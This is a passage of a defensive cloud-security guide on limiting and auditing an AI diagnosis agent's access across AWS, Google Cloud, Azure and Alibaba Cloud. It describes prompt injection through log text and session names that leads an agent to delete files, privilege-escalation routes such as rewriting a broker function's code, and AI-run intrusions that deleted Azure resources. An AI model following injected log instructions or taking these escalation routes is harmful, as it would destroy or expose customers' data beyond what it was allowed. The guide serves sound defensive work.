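CloudTrail's built-in event history goes back 90 days and contains only management events. To keep more, a company creates a trail, which saves the entries to a bucket. A trail created in the console covers every region by default. Customer 17 should leave it that way, since an attacker can call AWS through a region the company never uses.

The bucket should be in a separate account. Packt's *Logging API Activity with CloudTrail* notes that companies with many accounts often send all their logs to one account for auditing. Neither the agent nor the engineers who maintain it need permission to change or delete anything there. If customer 17 kept the logs in its production account, an intruder who became an administrator, as UNC6426 did, could delete them. An organisation-wide trail adds protection because the individual accounts can't switch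 it off.

The vendor needs the same arrangement for its own logs, which hold the other half of the evidence. It should agree with its customers how long to keep them, because a customer may not discover a theft for months.

CloudTrail entries also contain text that callers choose, including session names and the name of the software that made the call. If a company uses an AI agent to review its logs, an attacker could put an instruction for that agent in a session name. The reviewing agent should therefore have read-only access.

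### Alerts come after the act

CloudTrail usually delivers an entry within about five minutes of the call, though AWS doesn't promise this. Security software then has to search the new entries. Elastic runs its rule for suspicious role chains every five minutes, so ten minutes could pass before anyone sees an alert.

Some attackers need less time than that. On 28 November 2025, an intruder went from first access to administrator rights in eight minutes (Brucato and Clark, 2026, *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*). An alert can still limit what happens next, and the logs help a company find the damage. But only a control that acts before the call, such as a narrow permissions policy or an approval step, can stop the first deletion. A company therefore shouldn't give an agent a dangerous permission and rely on somebody noticing its misuse.

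In November 2026, Elastic Security Labs' *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* used CloudTrail to trace an AI-run intrusion it calls CyberStrikeAI. The attack involved eight AWS identities in four accounts over 16 days. The burst in the title is almost 400 calls a second, far too fast for a person typing. Elastic built two detections to catch the intrusion.

A burst like that is easy to recognise, but the activity over the 16 days is harder to spot because an attacker who moves between identities and accounts leaves only part of the pattern in each log. A rule that counts one identity's calls in one account can miss the rest, which is another reason to collect the logs in one place. Detections built from a single intrusion can also miss attackers who use other tools or work more slowly.

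Elastic's rule *AWS Discovery API Calls via CLI from a Single Resource* shows how hard it is to judge activity by its speed. It flags an identity that uses AWS's command-line program to make more than five different calls to list or describe resources within ten seconds. Elastic gives the rule a low severity and warns that administrators and automated systems may do this legitimately. The vendor's diagnosis agent probably would, since it begins each investigation by finding out which servers and logs exist.

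Customer 17 could exempt `AgentDiagnosis` to stop the false alarms, but that would also exempt anyone using a stolen diagnosis session. Checking which calls the session makes would work better. An agent that has never requested a secret and suddenly lists all of them is more suspicious than one that reads server status quickly.

*Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reports very rapid growth in successful attacks by AI agents, but also describes these attacks as noisy and therefore easier to notice than those of a careful human intruder.

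### Signals worth an alert

A few events are rare enough in the vendor's design to justify waking somebody up:

| Signal | Who can see it | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A role in use after months without activity | Customer 17 | A yearly task |
| A role assumption from a new network | Both companies | The vendor has moved its broker |
| A refused assumption of `AgentEntry` | Vendor only | A customer has edited its trust policy |
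| Roles assumed in an unusual order | Each company, for its own roles | A new feature |
| A new key that the broker didn't record | Vendor | The broker's log is late |
| Use of a decoy key | Whoever planted it | Almost none |

An alert on dormant roles would have worked well in the Qubole intrusions. It needs only a list of roles and the dates of their last legitimate use, not knowledge of the attacker's tools.

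Elastic's *AWS Rare Source AS Organization Activity* rule flags calls from unfamiliar networks. Its documented false alarms include VPNs, business travel and mobile hotspots. Most of those come from people moving around, so a similar rule should be much more accurate for a broker that always calls from the same addresses.

Refused calls are often the first sign that someone is exploring an account. In another of its worked cases, AWS describes a company whose early alerts included failed IAM operations in one region and unusual calls to Bedrock from another. Customer 17 can't see refused attempts to enter its account, but it can see calls that are refused once a caller is inside. If someone uses a stolen `AgentDiagnosis` session to try to assume `AgentRepair`, for example, the failed call appears in customer 17's log.

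Elastic's rule for role chains alerts the first time one particular role assumes another, and Elastic suggests keeping a list of expected pairs. With a broker, each customer has only four expected pairs: the broker's role to `customer-17`, `customer-17` to `AgentEntry`, and `AgentEntry` to `AgentDiagnosis` or `AgentRepair`. Any other pair should trigger an alert.

The rule has gaps. It matches only successful calls, so it would miss the refused attempt on `AgentRepair`. It also requires the caller's type to be `AssumedRole`, but customer 17's log records the vendor's role as `AWSAccount`, so the customer would get no alert if an unfamiliar role in the vendor's account assumed `AgentEntry`. Customer 17 needs a separate rule that checks the caller's unique ID. Neither rule would detect an expected pair at the wrong time, such as a repair session that no engineer had approved. The vendor can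 find these cases by comparing its broker's approvals with the customer's log.

A decoy key is the easiest of these alarms to set up. The decoys that hrbrmstr planted raised an alert when anyone tried them. In one case, the theft and the attempted use came from different machines, so blocking the address used to steal the key wouldn't have stopped its use. The vendor could leave a similar key in its agent's environment. The agent might try the key without any attacker involved, but the vendor would want to know about that too.

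### Finding out why the agent acted

CloudTrail shows that an `AgentRepair` session deleted `settings.json` at 14:12:40. The entry would look the same if the approved rollback required the deletion, if the agent mistook the file for an old copy, or if the agent followed a stranger's instruction in the shop's logs to remove it. To tell these apart, the vendor needs the agent's own records of what the model read, which tools it called, what they returned and any reasoning it wrote down.

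The task number links the two sets of records, so the vendor can search for task 4821 in the agent's records and `task-4821` in CloudTrail to find both records of the same job. The vendor can also match individual calls, because AWS returns an ID with each response and CloudTrail stores it as `requestID`. If the agent's tools save that ID, the vendor can match the deletion to exactly one tool call. A CloudTrail entry with no matching tool call suggests that some code bypassed the tools or that somebody else has the credentials.

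In the example, the agent's record might show that at 14:11:52 it read a search query telling any AI to delete the settings file, and called the deletion tool less than a minute later. That would point to prompt injection. It would also show that the repair session's permissions were too broad, since the engineer had approved a rollback, not a deletion.

Companies already collect such records on a large scale. Elastic Security Labs describes a system that captured 13 million tool calls by AI coding agents, including the commands they ran and the files they read. In another Elastic article, Marcus Jeffes searched 7,454 turns of his own agent sessions for risky behaviour. One session in seven needed review, and the agent's reasoning was more useful than the user's prompt for finding those sessions. We can't tell from one person's sessions how common the problem is elsewhere. A model's written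 reasoning is still a good place to start looking, although it isn't always the real cause of what the model did.

McCarthy and Ramati could examine one attack from both sides because the attacker's agent logs had leaked. The vendor can examine its own agent the same way if it saves the records before anything goes wrong.

Software outside the agent should write these records, because a misled agent could leave out the step that matters. The records will contain passages from customers' logs, so the vendor should remove any credentials before saving them and store each customer's records separately.

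## Testing the limits and measuring the blast radius

An agent's blast radius includes everything it could have done, not only the actions recorded in the logs. The vendor can work out the blast radius from the policies before anything goes wrong.

### Calculating what an identity can reach

Picture each user and role as a point on a diagram, with an arrow from one to another wherever the first can act as the second. The calculation has four steps:

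1. Start with a set that contains only the compromised identity.
2. Add every identity that a member of the set can act as.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.
4. List what the members of the set may do, and to which resources.

Unit 42's *IAM-Deescalate*, which presents a tool for removing risky connections between identities, gives a small example. User A can assume role B, which can create an access key for user C and start a server that runs under role D. User E is not connected to any of them. An attacker who takes over user A can therefore reach B, C and D, although only the first step is an AssumeRole call.

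A diagram of AssumeRole permissions alone would have missed C and D. Hu, Wang, Khurshid and colleagues (2023), in *TAC*, reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations and found five ways for an attacker to gain permissions:

| Way to gain permissions | Example |
|---|---|
| Ask AWS for them directly | Attach a broader policy to one's own user |
| Have an AWS service grant them to another identity | Update a CloudFormation template so that a function runs under a stronger role |
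| Inherit them | Add one's own user to a group |
| Run code under another identity | Replace the code of a Lambda function |
| Take over another identity's credentials | Create an access key for another user |

Any permission gained in one of these ways may create new arrows, so step 2 has to cover all five.

Suppose the vendor's credential broker is a Lambda function, and `agent-role-diagnosis` has permission to update the code of every function in the same account. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) explains that this permission helps an attacker only if a function exists, runs under a useful role and has something to invoke it. The broker meets the first two conditions, and every outage invokes it. A misled agent could therefore replace the broker's code and reach all 40 customers without changing a trust policy.

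The broad default role on AgentCore created the same kind of arrows between agents. Torkura (2026) turned that weakness into a repeatable test in *AgentCore or AgentSore*, and the attack itself took less than a minute.

### Three designs compared

The following figures are invented. Each of the vendor's 40 customers has 25 buckets of logs, which makes 1,000 in total. The vendor could give its agent access to them in three ways:

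- **One shared role.** Every customer's bucket policies let the agent's role read the logs directly.
- **A role for each customer.** Each role opens one customer's account, and the agent can assume any of them whenever it likes.
- **A broker with session policies.** The agent receives credentials only for its current task, and these cover three buckets.

| What the attacker controls | Shared role | Role for each customer | Broker and session policies |
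|---|---|---|---|
| One stolen session used to read logs | 1,000 buckets | 25 buckets | 3 buckets |
| The agent | 1,000 buckets | 1,000 buckets | 3 buckets |
| The broker | No broker | No broker | 1,000 buckets |

Separate roles limit the damage only if an attacker steals one customer session and nothing else. Prompt injection gives the attacker control of the agent, which can still assume every customer's role. The attacker then has to make more calls than with a shared role, but can reach the same 1,000 buckets.

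The broker removes those arrows. On its own, it would cut the agent's reach from 1,000 buckets to 25, and the session policy then cuts it to three. A vendor that can't build both should start with the broker.

The figure of three depends on each task running in its own isolated environment. If one program handled five outages at once, it would hold five task tokens, and an attacker could reach 15 buckets.

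*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that setting permissions for each task is feasible, because an agent's task arrives as text and software can work out the necessary permissions from it when assigning the work. The vendor's fixed table of systems and buckets is safer where it is practical, because a task's text may quote something a stranger wrote.

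#### Counting time and write access

Counting the buckets an agent can reach doesn't account for how long it has access or whether it can read or delete their contents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a measure called authority-time, which adds up the extra authority an agent holds over the course of a task. It suggests a weight of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for changing settings or other people's access.

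The same weights can be applied to everything an attacker could reach through the agent in one hour. Suppose each customer also has one bucket of software releases that the agent can write to during repairs:

| Design | Calculation | Weighted minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared role | (1,000 × 1 + 40 × 3) × 60 | 67,200 |
| Role for each customer | (1,000 × 1 + 40 × 3) × 60 | 67,200 |
| Broker and session policies | (3 × 1 × 60) + (1 × 3 × 5) | 195 |

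The last row assumes that an engineer approves one repair and that write permission lasts five minutes. Without an approval, the total is 180.

These totals help compare designs, but they don't estimate harm. The weights ignore confidentiality, so a bucket of passwords counts the same as a bucket of server temperatures. Parkinson and colleagues also note that a disclosure can happen in seconds. An attacker who copies a customer database in the first minute gains little from the other 59 minutes. The vendor should keep the list of resources beside the total.

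Time limits need checking too. If roles can assume one another in a loop, as in the case SpecterOps described, the one-hour limit on each session does not limit the total time of access.

### An acceptance test

The calculation can be wrong if someone misreads a policy, so the vendor and customer 17 should also test the real roles before the agent starts work and after any change to the policies.

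The first call should be a valid one, made from the `customer-17` role on the broker's network with the right external ID. It should succeed and leave an entry with the same `sharedEventID` in both companies' logs. AWS lists a deleted role and an incorrect ARN among the causes of failed AssumeRole calls, so without a successful call first, a typo could make every later refusal look like a pass.

The testers then change one thing at a time:

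| Test | Expected result | Expected log entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assume `AgentEntry` without an external ID | Access denied | Refused AssumeRole in the vendor's log only |
| 2. Use customer 23's external ID | Access denied | Same as test 1 |
| 3. Use the right ID from the wrong vendor role | Access denied | Same as test 1, with the wrong role as caller |
| 4. Use the right role and ID from the wrong network | Access denied | Same as test 1, with the outside address |
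| 5. Request two hours for `customer-17` from the broker's role | Error about the one-hour chaining limit | Failed AssumeRole in the vendor's log, with no new key |
| 6. Write a file to a test bucket as `AgentDiagnosis` | Access denied | Refused PutObject in customer 17's log, if data events are on |
| 7. Revoke a task while it is making harmless requests | Requests succeed, then fail | The policy change, then refused requests, in customer 17's log |

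The vendor's sign-up check already makes calls much like the first two. The refused calls in the first four tests appear only in the vendor's log, so the vendor has to show those entries to customer 17.

For test 3, the vendor should create a temporary role with permission to assume `AgentEntry`. Without that permission, the call would fail in the vendor's own account, and the test would show nothing about customer 17's trust policy.

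Test 5 can reveal that somebody has replaced the broker's role with a permanent key. A call signed with a user's permanent key isn't role chaining, so it can obtain a longer session if the target role permits one. The vendor should therefore raise the maximum session length of `customer-17` to two hours for the test. Otherwise, that setting could block the request regardless of the kind of credentials the broker had.

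Testers should run test 6 first without a session policy and then with one, because a read-only session policy would block the write even if the role itself were far too broad. They should use a new file name so that an unexpectedly successful write doesn't replace an existing file.

A request for server status works well in test 7 because CloudTrail records it by default. Customer 17 should time how long the requests keep succeeding after it adds the denial for the task's source identity, and include that delay in any calculation of how long an attacker could keep access. Parkinson and colleagues point out that requests already in progress can finish after a revocation, so a large download may continue beyond that delay. The testers should also check that the broker refuses to issue new credentials under the closed task, and that a second task keeps working throughout.

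### What access analysis tools find and miss

IAM Access Analyzer lists the outsiders who can enter an account, and it can also look for access that nobody uses. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings*, this covers roles, keys, passwords and permissions that go unused over a period the company chooses. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* says the company must create a separate analyser for unused access. AWS charges for this analyser by the number of users and roles, while findings about outsiders are free.

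The analyser reports unused permissions by service and action. If `AgentDiagnosis` reads only three of customer 17's 25 buckets, it has still used its permission to read files, so the analyser won't report that its access to the other 22 is unused. For some services, the analyser can't report on individual actions. It also works from the policies attached to roles, so it can miss access that a bucket's own policy grants.

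If an agent carelessly uses a permission it doesn't need, a usage report would still count that permission as used, which can make it look necessary. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases.

Other tools search for chains of access between users and roles. PMapper, from the security company NCC Group, does this by simulating policies on the user's own computer. Prowler's *Attack Paths* describes a newer tool that maps permissions together with other security weaknesses.

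These tools miss many known routes. Datadog Security Labs found that none of the open-source tools it evaluated could detect 27 of the 65 routes in its library. Hu and colleagues measured how many attacks three popular tools missed:

| Test set | PMapper | Pacu | Cloudsplaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 AI-generated configurations | 12% | 20% | 26% |
| 31 public examples | 29% | 32% | 39% |
| 2 real company configurations | 100% | 100% | 100% |

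The two real configurations included attacks of five or more steps. Hu and colleagues' tool found every attack in all three sets, but the same team designed the largest test set, and there were only two real cases. Datadog Security Labs has published more than 100 practice environments that a company can use to test its scanner independently.

Tools can also report risks that no longer exist. Unit 42 found that Cloudsplaining kept reporting 14 risks after an explicit denial had removed them, because it evaluated each policy separately.

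These tools also can't show the whole chain in the vendor's design, because each company can scan only its own accounts. The broker's decisions are in its code, not in AWS policies, so a scan of the vendor's account would show no arrow from the agent to customer 17's roles. The vendor has to add that arrow by hand and note when the broker issues credentials.

### How much excess access studies have found

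Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026) reports that 52% of non-human identities had critical excessive permissions, compared with 37% of human ones. It also found that 70% of roles for Bedrock agents were inactive. The data came from Tenable's cloud security product, so the figures describe companies that use it.

Tenable also found that 14% of organisations had exposed more than 75% of their cloud resources to outside companies, a figure that is closer to a measure of blast radius. In those organisations, one compromised vendor could do almost as much damage as a compromised administrator.

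*Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) compares the permissions granted to 789 open-source applications with the AWS calls in their code. The applications contained 1,293 Lambda functions, which run under roles just as agents do. Developers had granted 538,390 permissions, but the code needed 1,896.

That total overstates the typical case, because the 184 applications with wildcards in their lists of actions account for about 98% of it. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. Twelve applications had permissions they didn't need that could help an attacker avoid detection, such as permission to switch off CloudTrail. The total also doesn't measure which resources the permissions cover, and 354 applications had a policy that applied to every resource.

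*SkillScope* (2026) examined agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that teach an agent to do a job. It confirmed excessive privileges in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or about 10%. Most of the problems were in the written instructions, which an AWS policy scanner wouldn't check.

Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) is the largest study, though it measured people rather than agents. It covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions in business applications, and finds that 96% of the permissions went unused over 90 days. Much of this comes from people who hardly use an application. Among those who took any action, 83% of permissions went unused. Oso, which sells access-control software, warns that agents will inherit these permissions, but that happens only if a company lets its agents run under employees' accounts.

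Many companies would struggle to measure this for their own agents. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of surveyed organisations couldn't clearly tell AI agent activity from human activity.

### Removing permissions without breaking rare tasks

A 90-day report can't show whether a role needs a permission once a year. Suppose `AgentDiagnosis` can read the settings of customer 17's backup system, but the agent needs them only when a database fails to restore. If customer 17 deletes the permission because nobody has used it, the customer may discover the mistake during a serious outage.

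A safer way to remove permissions is to:

1. List the unused permissions and ask the people who run each system which rare tasks need them.
2. Move permissions for real but rare tasks to a separate role that requires approval.
3. Block the remaining unused permissions with an explicit denial, without deleting them yet.
4. Practise the rare tasks in a test account with the same denial in place.
5. Delete the permissions if no legitimate task has failed after an agreed period.

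Unit 42's tool also adds denials instead of deleting permissions, and it can undo those denials. Reversing a denial during an outage is much quicker than reconstructing an old policy.

When AWS denies an agent's request, somebody should find out why the agent made the request before allowing it. AWS lists adding permissions in response to errors without investigating them as a common mistake. The request might come from a forgotten yearly task, but it might also come from an instruction hidden in a log.

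Reading the code can reveal rare tasks that don't appear in logs. Yeboah-Duako and Datta tested their reduced policies on 31 functions from real applications. One function failed because of a missing permission. Its code called AWS through an outside library that their analysis couldn't follow. They couldn't fully test some of the others because of problems unrelated to the policies.

This method can't predict everything an agent will do, because the model chooses its actions as it works. But the code of the agent's tools is fixed, so the vendor can list the AWS calls each tool might make. If an agent can run its own commands, the vendor can't make such a list and has to decide which calls to allow.

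AWS recommends reviewing agents' permissions every quarter. The review should also cover permissions the agent keeps requesting through the approval process. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that the owner consider making such permissions permanent, but warn that frequent use doesn't show permanent access is safe. For example, if the agent needs the repair role every week, customer 17 might speed up approvals but still require one each time.

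## Doing the same in Google Cloud, Azure and Alibaba Cloud

Some of the vendor's 40 customers may keep their systems with another cloud provider. The credential broker, the narrow permissions, the separate identity for each customer and the approval before repairs all carry over, because they consist of the vendor's own software and ordinary permissions. Alibaba Cloud also has close equivalents of AssumeRole and the external ID, but Google Cloud and Azure have no close equivalent of either.

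### Google Cloud: one request for the whole chain

Google Cloud keeps resources in projects, much as AWS keeps them in accounts. Programs run as service accounts, which are identities with email-style addresses. A role on Google Cloud is a list of permissions that an administrator grants to an identity, and a program can't assume it as it would an AWS role. A program gains other permissions by obtaining a token for another service account, which Google calls impersonation.

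Suppose customer 17's project contains two service accounts, `agent-diagnosis` and `agent-repair`. The vendor's project contains `customer-17` and `broker`, the account that the credential broker runs as. Google Cloud's *Create short-lived credentials for multiple service accounts* explains how to connect service accounts in a delegation chain. Each account needs the Service Account Token Creator role on the next one, so the vendor grants `broker` the role on `customer-17`, and customer 17 grants `customer-17` the role on `agent-diagnosis`.

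The broker then asks for an `agent-diagnosis` token in a single request, which contains these fields (along with one for the token's scope):

```
{
  "delegates": [
    "projects/-/serviceAccounts/customer-17@vendor-example.iam.gserviceaccount.com"
  ],
  "lifetime": "300s"
}
```

The `delegates` list contains only the intermediate accounts in the chain, in order. As on AWS, the token represents only the final account, so it doesn't include the earlier accounts' permissions. Unlike on AWS, the broker never receives credentials for the intermediate accounts, so it can't leak them.

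A thief who controls the broker could still request a `customer-17` token separately, because the Token Creator role allows that too. The vendor can prevent this with a custom role on `customer-17` that contains only `iam.serviceAccounts.implicitDelegation`, the permission to pass a request along.

An access token lasts for at most an hour by default. An administrator can use an organisation policy to raise the limit to 12 hours for chosen service accounts, and the higher limit also applies to delegated requests. Customer 17 should keep the one-hour limit for its agent accounts. The token in the example lasts five minutes, a third as long as the shortest AWS session. Tokens don't renew themselves, so the three-hour log analysis needs the same kind of renewal code as before.

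The Token Creator role also lets its holder sign JWTs and binary data as the service account. A JWT signed for a service outside Google can last 12 hours, and signed binary data stays valid until the account's signing key expires. The one-hour limit on access tokens doesn't apply to either, but they matter only where a service accepts them.

Google blocks one version of the loop that SpecterOps used on AWS. According to Google Cloud, a service account's short-lived credential can't create a new access token for the same account, because thieves could otherwise refresh stolen tokens indefinitely. Two accounts that can impersonate each other might still form a loop, so impersonation grants should run in one direction only.

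Google's nearest equivalent of a session policy is a Credential Access Boundary, which reduces a token's permissions before the broker hands it over. It works with Cloud Storage, so it could limit the agent to the web shop's three log buckets. For most other services, the vendor and customer 17 would need a separate service account with fewer permissions.

### Separating customers without an external ID

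If the vendor used one service account for all customers, customer 23 could enter the name of customer 17's project on the vendor's website and read the results, as it could with a role ARN on AWS. A post on agwa.name about connecting SSLMate, a certificate company, to its customers' Google Cloud accounts describes finding only one hint of a solution, deep in an FAQ, where Google suggests that a vendor might create a service account for each customer to avoid confused deputy problems.

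With a separate service account for each customer, customer 17 grants access only to `customer-17`. If customer 23 requests customer 17's resources, the vendor's software uses `customer-23`, and Google refuses the request. The caller's identity serves the same purpose as the external ID. As with external IDs, the software has to choose the service account based on the customer's login.

With this method, unlike with external IDs, customers can't forget to add a condition. They can still grant access too widely, for example to a group that contains all of the vendor's service accounts. The vendor should therefore test each new connection with the customer's own service account and then with a spare account that belongs to no customer. The first request should succeed and the second should fail.

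### Federation and Google's audit logs

The vendor can keep its broker in AWS and still serve customers on Google Cloud. Workload identity federation lets a Google project accept identities from AWS, Azure or another provider. The broker presents proof of its AWS role to Google's Security Token Service, receives a Google token, and uses that to impersonate `customer-17`, so the vendor stores no Google key. The vendor should restrict the connection to the broker's role, or other roles in the same AWS account might be able to use it.

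According to Mitiga, a cloud security company, Google's audit logs record the exchange as a call to `ExchangeToken` and the impersonation that follows as a call to `GenerateAccessToken`. If the outside identity is an Azure managed identity, its object ID appears in the `principalSubject` field.

Delegation is easier to follow in Google's logs than in CloudTrail. When the agent reads a file, the log entry lists `agent-diagnosis` as the caller and can include `serviceAccountDelegationInfo`. Google Cloud's *Class ServiceAccountDelegationInfo (2.70.0)* defines this as the identity delegation history of the service account. On AWS, an investigator has to reconstruct that history by matching key IDs across several entries.

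The history identifies only accounts, so it won't show that the broker was working on task 4821. The agent's tools can add the task number in a request header, `X-Goog-Request-Reason`, which Google copies into the log. But whoever holds the token can send a different value, unlike a source identity on AWS, which stays fixed. The broker's own record of each token request is better evidence of which task it was working on.

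Customer 17 also has to switch on Data Access logs for its storage and for IAM. Without them, the customer may have no record of the files the agent read or the tokens that gave it access.

### Azure: separate identities instead of a chain

An Azure subscription holds resources, while a tenant holds an organisation's identities in Microsoft Entra ID. A program signs in as a service principal, which is an application's identity within one tenant. It can prove who it is with a secret or certificate, but a thief can copy those. There are two safer options:

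- A managed identity is a service principal whose credentials Azure creates and renews. The program requests tokens from an endpoint on its own machine.
- A federated credential is a rule that makes Entra ID accept a token from another identity provider in place of a secret.

Azure has no AssumeRole call. As on Google Cloud, a role is a list of permissions, and an administrator assigns it to an identity for a subscription, a resource group or a single resource. All of the identity's assigned roles apply whenever it makes a request, and the broker can't narrow an ordinary token with a session policy.

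The vendor therefore has to replace the chain with separate identities. For customer 17, it could register two applications in its own tenant, `c17-diagnosis` and `c17-repair`. An administrator at customer 17 approves both, which creates a service principal for each in the customer's tenant. The administrator then assigns roles that let `c17-diagnosis` read server status and logs, and let `c17-repair` restart servers and roll back releases. The broker gives the agent a token for `c17-diagnosis` and requests one for `c17-repair` only after an engineer approves the repair.

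The broker can do this without a stored secret. It runs under a managed identity, and each application has a federated credential that accepts that identity's tokens. The broker exchanges its own token for one that works in customer 17's tenant. This exchange is the closest Azure comes to role chaining, and the new token has only the application's permissions.

Azure separates managing a storage account from reading its contents, so the general Reader role covers the account's settings but not its files. To give access to the files, the broker can create a shared access signature, a signed token that allows chosen operations on chosen containers until a set time. A read-only signature for the web shop's three log containers would limit access much as the session policy does on AWS.

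Access tokens from Entra ID usually last 60 to 90 minutes, but a managed identity's token can last about 24 hours. That gives a thief longer to use a stolen token, which is another reason to keep the managed identity in the broker and off the agent's machine. Azure checks permissions when it receives a request, so if a token leaks, customer 17 can cut off its access by removing the identity's role assignments. The change may not take effect for several minutes.

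#### Access across tenants

Many vendors register a single application that all their customers approve. One application is easier to maintain than 80, but it makes a confused deputy attack possible. Customer 23 could enter customer 17's tenant and subscription IDs, and the vendor's application would have permission to access that subscription.

Separate applications prevent this the same way separate service accounts do on Google Cloud. A vendor that keeps one application has to verify which tenant each customer controls. It can require an administrator of that tenant to sign in during registration, then take the tenant ID from the signed login token. It shouldn't accept an ID typed by someone or sent back by the browser in a URL, because a customer can alter either one.

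The vendor could also use Azure Lighthouse, a service for companies that manage other companies' systems. Customer 17 delegates a subscription or resource group to identities in the vendor's tenant, which can then work on it without signing in to the customer's tenant. Lighthouse doesn't support roles that include access to the contents of resources, so it can't give the agent permission to read files in storage. Service principals can't use its feature for temporary access with approval, so the vendor's broker would still have to enforce approval for repairs. If all 40 customers delegate access to the same identity, the vendor has the confused deputy problem again.

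#### Identities for agents

Microsoft also has identities designed for AI agents, called Entra Agent ID. A company creates a blueprint, which describes one kind of agent and holds the credentials, and then creates agent identities from it. These identities have their own permissions but no credentials, so the blueprint must obtain tokens for them. An agent can act under its own permissions or on behalf of a person who has signed in.

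For the vendor, this would make the diagnosis agent easy to find in the logs and keep it separate from ordinary software. It wouldn't shrink the blast radius by itself, because whoever controls a blueprint's credentials can obtain tokens for every agent identity made from it. A blueprint shared by all 40 customers would therefore be as valuable to a thief as the broker. The vendor should keep those credentials in the broker and consider a separate blueprint for each customer.

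#### What Azure's logs show

Azure keeps the evidence in two kinds of log. Entra ID's sign-in logs record when a service principal or managed identity obtained a token, for which service and from which address. The activity log records changes to resources, such as a deleted storage account. An investigator can often match entries in the two logs by the token's unique ID, which the activity log stores as `uti`.

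Azure's activity log leaves out ordinary read requests. If a misled agent lists every server in customer 17's subscription, the customer may see the sign-in but not the listing. To record who read a file, customer 17 has to switch on resource logs for the storage account, much as it would switch on data events in CloudTrail.

### The JADEPUFFER deletions

In September 2026, Microsoft published an account of attackers who used two stolen service principals to destroy a company's Azure resources. Microsoft calls the activity Storm-3168. Weizman and Mudi (2026), in *Storm-3168*, link the intrusion to JADEPUFFER, an attacker already known for using an AI agent to run an entire ransomware attack.

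The attack took about 18 hours in early June, according to The Hacker News' *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (2026). One service principal spent nearly 16 of those hours exploring and made more than 300 read operations on servers, subscriptions and other resources. The second started 90 minutes after the first and listed the servers and resource groups in two subscriptions within five seconds.

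After about 16 hours, the second service principal listed stores of application settings, probably to look for credentials. It then carried out more than 150 operations in 35 minutes to destroy resources or collect credentials. The deletions took about seven minutes and included over 100 attempts on storage accounts, most of which succeeded. The attackers also tried to delete several SQL databases, but every attempt failed because they happened to use an API version that didn't support that type of database, rather than because a security control stopped them.

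Microsoft found no ransom note and couldn't verify whether the attackers had copied any data, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details AI-Enabled Cyberattacks on Cloud Systems and Email* (2026).

A role without permission to delete storage accounts would have been the most helpful limit. Elastic's *Azure Storage Account Deletions by User* says that deleting one requires the Contributor or Owner role, though a custom role can also include the permission. Contributor and Owner both allow far more than a diagnosis agent needs. If the second service principal had been limited to a read-only role, Azure would have refused all the deletions, however quickly the attackers attempted them.

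Shorter-lived tokens would have made little difference. The deletions took seven minutes, while an Entra ID token usually lasts 60 to 90 minutes, and someone who holds a service principal's secret can keep requesting new tokens. Limiting the service principal to one resource group would have helped, even if it legitimately needed permission to delete storage, because it could have destroyed only the accounts in that group.

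A resource lock is a useful second barrier. Tenable's *Ensure Azure Resource Manager ReadOnly locks are considered for Azure Storage Accounts* explains that nobody can delete an account with a read-only lock until the lock is removed. This lock also blocks `listKeys`, an operation that returns the account's shared keys, which a thief could keep using after the token expired. But it can interfere with normal work, and Microsoft advises against it for accounts that hold Azure Files or tables. A lock that only prevents deletion causes less trouble but doesn't protect the keys.

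JADEPUFFER also targeted recovery locks, so a lock helps only if the attacker lacks permission to remove it. The Contributor role can't remove locks, but Owner can. An agent's identity should have no permission to change locks, even if its repairs sometimes involve deleting things.

Customers can also limit data loss from deletion. Microsoft (2025) describes immutability settings, which prevent accounts and files from being deleted or modified, and soft delete and versioning, which help recover deleted or overwritten files. Soft delete for files doesn't protect them if an attacker deletes the whole storage account, so important data also needs a backup that the agent's identity can't reach.

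LaPorte (2026), in *Your Cloud Permissions Worked Exactly as Designed. That Was the Problem*, argues that least privilege limits what a stolen identity can reach, but only independent safeguards can stop it from destroying what it reaches. This is right for an identity that needs permission to delete. If an identity doesn't need that permission, least privilege can also prevent deletion. For example, a diagnosis identity can reach a thousand storage accounts without being able to delete any of them.

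Microsoft (2026) reports that in another Azure intrusion, an attacker it calls Storm-2949 tried to add new credentials to a compromised service principal but failed because it didn't have sufficient permissions. The credentials would have kept the access open after the company recovered the stolen user accounts. The vendor's agents shouldn't be able to add credentials to any identity, including their own.

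JADEPUFFER's victim had 16 hours to notice the exploration, but a company can't count on that much time. EconoTimes also reports Microsoft's finding that another group, Storm-0940, used an AI tool against hundreds of organisations and in several cases gained privileged access within three hours.

### Alibaba Cloud: nearly the same design as AWS

The vendor can keep most of its AWS design on Alibaba Cloud, where Resource Access Management (RAM) is the counterpart to IAM. As Alibaba Cloud describes it, a RAM role works much like an AWS role, and its temporary tokens come from a service also called STS.

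The external ID works in the same way too. Alibaba Cloud's *Securely share resources with third parties* tells customers to add one to the trust policy of any role they give to an outside company. Customer 17's policy for `AgentEntry` would look like this:

```
{
  "Version": "1",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Principal": {
        "RAM": ["acs:ram::1111111111111111:role/customer-17"]
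      },
      "Action": "sts:AssumeRole",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": { "sts:ExternalId": "c17-8f2e0b7a" }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The version number, the principal's label and the format of the role's address differ from those on AWS, so the vendor needs a separate template. The rules for generating and testing external IDs stay the same because the risk is the same. Praetorian's *Alibaba Cloud Cross Account Trust* shows that an attacker could get into another customer's account through a shared vendor, as customer 23 could on AWS.

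Alibaba recommends that outside companies using its command-line program start with their own credentials, such as an AccessKey, and then assume the customer's role. This advice deserves caution because an AccessKey is permanent, so a vendor that uses one has the kind of secret that exposed Qubole's customers on AWS. If the broker runs on an Alibaba server, it can use a role attached to that server and store no key.

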